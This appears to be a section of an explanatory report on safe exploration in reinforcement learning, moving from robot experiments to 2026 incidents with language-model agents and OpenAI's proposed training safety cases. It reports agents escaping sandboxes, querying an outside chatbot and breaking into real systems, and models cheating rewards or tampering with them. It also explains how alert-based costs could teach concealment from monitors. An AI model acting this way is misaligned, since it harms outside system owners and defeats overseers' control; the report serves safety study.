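A fairer test would give every method the same simulator, recordings or safe policy and count the failures that occurred in producing them. A method that needs 2,000 failures to build its filter and none afterwards may be preferable to one that fails 500 times on every new task, because it will have caused fewer failures in total after five tasks. If the first 2,000 failures would have to happen on a real machine, however, the designer may never reach the fifth task.

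## Learning outside the simulator

A robot can learn a policy on its own hardware, or learn it in a simulator and then run the finished policy on the hardware. Only learning on the hardware tests safe exploration in the real world, because a finished policy no longer explores. Language-model agents, a less familiar case, learn inside isolated computer systems, but in 2026 some of their actions reached real systems outside.

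### A race car that learned on the track

Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER, their method that hands control back to a cautious known policy, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car operated at 60 steps per second, and delays in its controls and position tracking made the effect of each command harder to predict. The cautious policy came from a simulator, but later learning used drives on the real track.

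The experiment was repeated with five seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the reward of its starting policy, and its average cost met the limit throughout learning. This is direct evidence that an agent can improve on a physical machine while staying within a limit.

However, the average over five runs could hide a bad run. The experiment also divides learning into separate drives, each from a new starting position. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work both learning without resets and constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states.

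### A humanoid and a drone that learned in simulation

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. In 2025, As and colleagues had likewise finished training SPiDR policies in simulation before moving them to two physical robots.

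Unlike a Lagrangian method, their algorithm, RSGF-RL, slows its own learning as the policy approaches the safety limit. Let V be the average safety cost minus the limit, so that V is negative while the policy is safe. For a policy with a single adjustable number, each update ξ must satisfy

α × V + V′ × ξ + (β/2) × ξ² ≤ 0

where V′ is the rate at which V changes with that number, and α and β are positive settings. Among the updates that meet this condition, the algorithm picks the one closest to the update that reward alone would favour.

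Suppose α = β = 1, V′ = 0.1, and reward alone favours an update of 1. If V is −0.02, the largest permitted update is about 0.12. If V is zero, the policy does not move. If V is 0.004, the policy must move back by at least 0.055.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts safe exceeds the limit by at most a small margin throughout training. The margin depends on errors in the estimates, and shrinking it takes many episodes. Suppose the policy has 100,000 parameters, each gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, and the designer wants a sampling error of 0.05 and 90% confidence over 1,000 updates. The formula then requires about 1.8 billion episodes per update. At 10 seconds per episode, a single robot would need more than 500 years for each update. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement and the policies were safer in practice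 than the proof guarantees.

They also wanted to limit the chance of reaching any unsafe state in an episode, but constraining that chance directly tended to stall learning, so they used a cost for each unsafe step instead. Without discounting, a low enough limit on this cost guarantees the one they wanted, by Boole's inequality. Discounting weakens the guarantee. In a 500-step episode with a discount of 0.99, aiming for at most a 1% chance of reaching an unsafe state guarantees only that the chance is at most about 30%.

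In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than under ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only when the penalty was well chosen, and the right value varied between tasks.

There is much less evidence from hardware. The drone avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and the humanoid policies transferred without further training. The main account doesn't give the number of hardware trials or a failure rate. A more basic limitation is that every exploratory mistake happened in simulation, so these trials test whether a policy still works on hardware, not whether a robot can learn there safely.

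### Language models that learn by using tools

A language model becomes an agent when it can act through tools, for example by running code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is the policy, each tool use is an action, and the score is the reward. Developers run the attempts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep mistakes from affecting real systems, much as a simulator does.

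On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached outside its permitted network and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes what appears to be the same event. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models afterwards.

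The monitoring was fast by human standards, but an agent that takes one action every five seconds could take 216 actions in those 18 minutes.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a different kind of trouble during training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a February run in which a model found ways to earn reward without doing its tasks properly. The model wrote notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and added many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

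In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. An environment here is a task with its tools, sandbox and grader. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from rewards a model could cheat to broken tasks. It returned them to training only after repairs. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

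### Pauses that followed failures in evaluations

The pauses of summer 2026 followed incidents in evaluations, where developers or outside testers measure what a model can do. An evaluation does not update the model, so harm during one is not harm from learning. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its records and reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations by a third party.

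Both companies also restricted training in response. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a classifier, a program to detect dangerous behaviour. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones. Many workloads for Astra, then its upcoming model, also stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

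OpenAI tested the new monitoring on recordings of the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, so the result is weaker evidence about how the system would handle a new kind of attack.

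### Dangers nobody listed

Safety Gym lists five kinds of danger. A company that trains a general-purpose agent cannot write a comparable list, because the agent can combine its tools in too many ways. OpenAI monitors for broad categories such as unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. These categories cover much more than a list of forbidden squares, but someone still has to recognise each new case as belonging to one of them.

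*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI found during limited internal use of a model, not during training, and that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. Like the fear model, these evaluations could be built only after the first failure.

Unforeseen harm also has no cost signal. A simulated robot receives a cost signal when it enters a marked hazard, but a language-model agent that does harm its designers never considered receives only the grader's score. If the harmful act helped complete the task, the score goes up and training makes the act more likely.

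Developers could turn a monitor's alerts into a cost, but the agent would then learn to avoid alerts rather than harm. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of open violations and 30% of concealed ones. The measured cost of 100 violations would be 90 if they were open and 30 if they were concealed. Training with a constrained algorithm would therefore favor concealment, even though the harm is the same. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding this kind of evasion. The cost-budget benchmarks described earlier don't have this problem because their simulators record every step that meets the definition of unsafe.

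### Harm that a reset cannot undo

Developers can partly imitate a simulator's reset by restoring an earlier copy of a language model, as Anthropic did in February. This removes what the model learned since that copy was saved, but it doesn't undo the model's actions in the outside world. If an agent deletes a stranger's files during training, restoring the model doesn't bring them back.

Exploration may also harm people who have no part in the experiment. If the race car hits a tyre, the researchers repair their own car, but if a training agent breaks into an outside computer, the computer's owner suffers the damage without having agreed to any risk. A cost budget is hard to justify in the second case, because the company that gains from faster learning would be choosing how much harm other people must accept. The September query to a public chatbot may have harmed nobody, but OpenAI could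 not reset the outside service as it could a simulator.

### What OpenAI asks for before a run continues

In other industries, safety engineers often have to make a safety case before anyone may use a system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on one of the most capable models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

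The documentation should cover three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training reduces the model's tendency to misbehave. Developers should check training data and environments for flaws, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment limits what the model can reach. Developers should attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records of the agent's activity that nobody can alter.
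- Monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

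According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings.

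Unlike the budget in a CMDP, these procedures do not set a limit on harm. That suits a setting where nobody can list the failures in advance, but it leaves the reviewers to judge how much risk is acceptable, and they work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. A veto and a written dissent make warnings harder to ignore but do not remove this conflict of interest. thezvi doubts whether the measures would be enough but considers them far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implements them.

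### Exploration, containment or specification

Wendl and colleagues call their problem safe exploration. Anthropic doesn't use the term in its account of the 2026 incidents, which it blames on poor operational security and on models that reasoned past inconvenient evidence and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI organises its guidelines around alignment training, containment and monitoring.

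On the containment view, unsafe exploration is acceptable if nothing the agent does can affect the outside world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment. On this view, the September incident was a containment failure, and the remedy is stronger containment.

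But exploration also tests the barrier. If each training episode has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a gap, a million episodes have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A more capable agent may have a higher chance per episode, and reward reinforces the use of any gap that helps with its task. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models.

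Fortune (2026) reports that both companies partly attributed the problem to their training environments, which can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments with exploitable flaws. In simulated scenarios afterwards, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports a causal link between rewarded cheating and this behavior, although ordinary training mixes flawed environments with sound ones. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

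One way to separate the two problems is to ask what the agent would do if it knew the consequences of its actions. A cliff-walking agent would avoid the cliff if it knew the cliff's location, because falling reduces its reward. An agent that earns reward by cheating would keep cheating even if it knew the consequences, so safer exploration would not help. Nor would safer exploration fix a badly specified cost in a CMDP.

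The evaluation incidents are hard to classify. The testers had told Claude that its environment was a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic is still investigating how far the models realised that the systems they reached were real. If they did not realise this, ignorance of the consequences played a part, as it does in exploration; otherwise, the main problem was what they were willing to do.

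The September incident happened during learning, so it falls within safe exploration as defined here if reaching the outside network counts as a harmful event. None of the benchmark methods would have prevented it on its own. A Lagrangian method needs a cost for the act, a safety filter needs a model of the act's consequences, and SOOPER needs a cautious policy that is known to be safe. For an agent with access to general-purpose tools, supplying any one of these is most of the difficulty.
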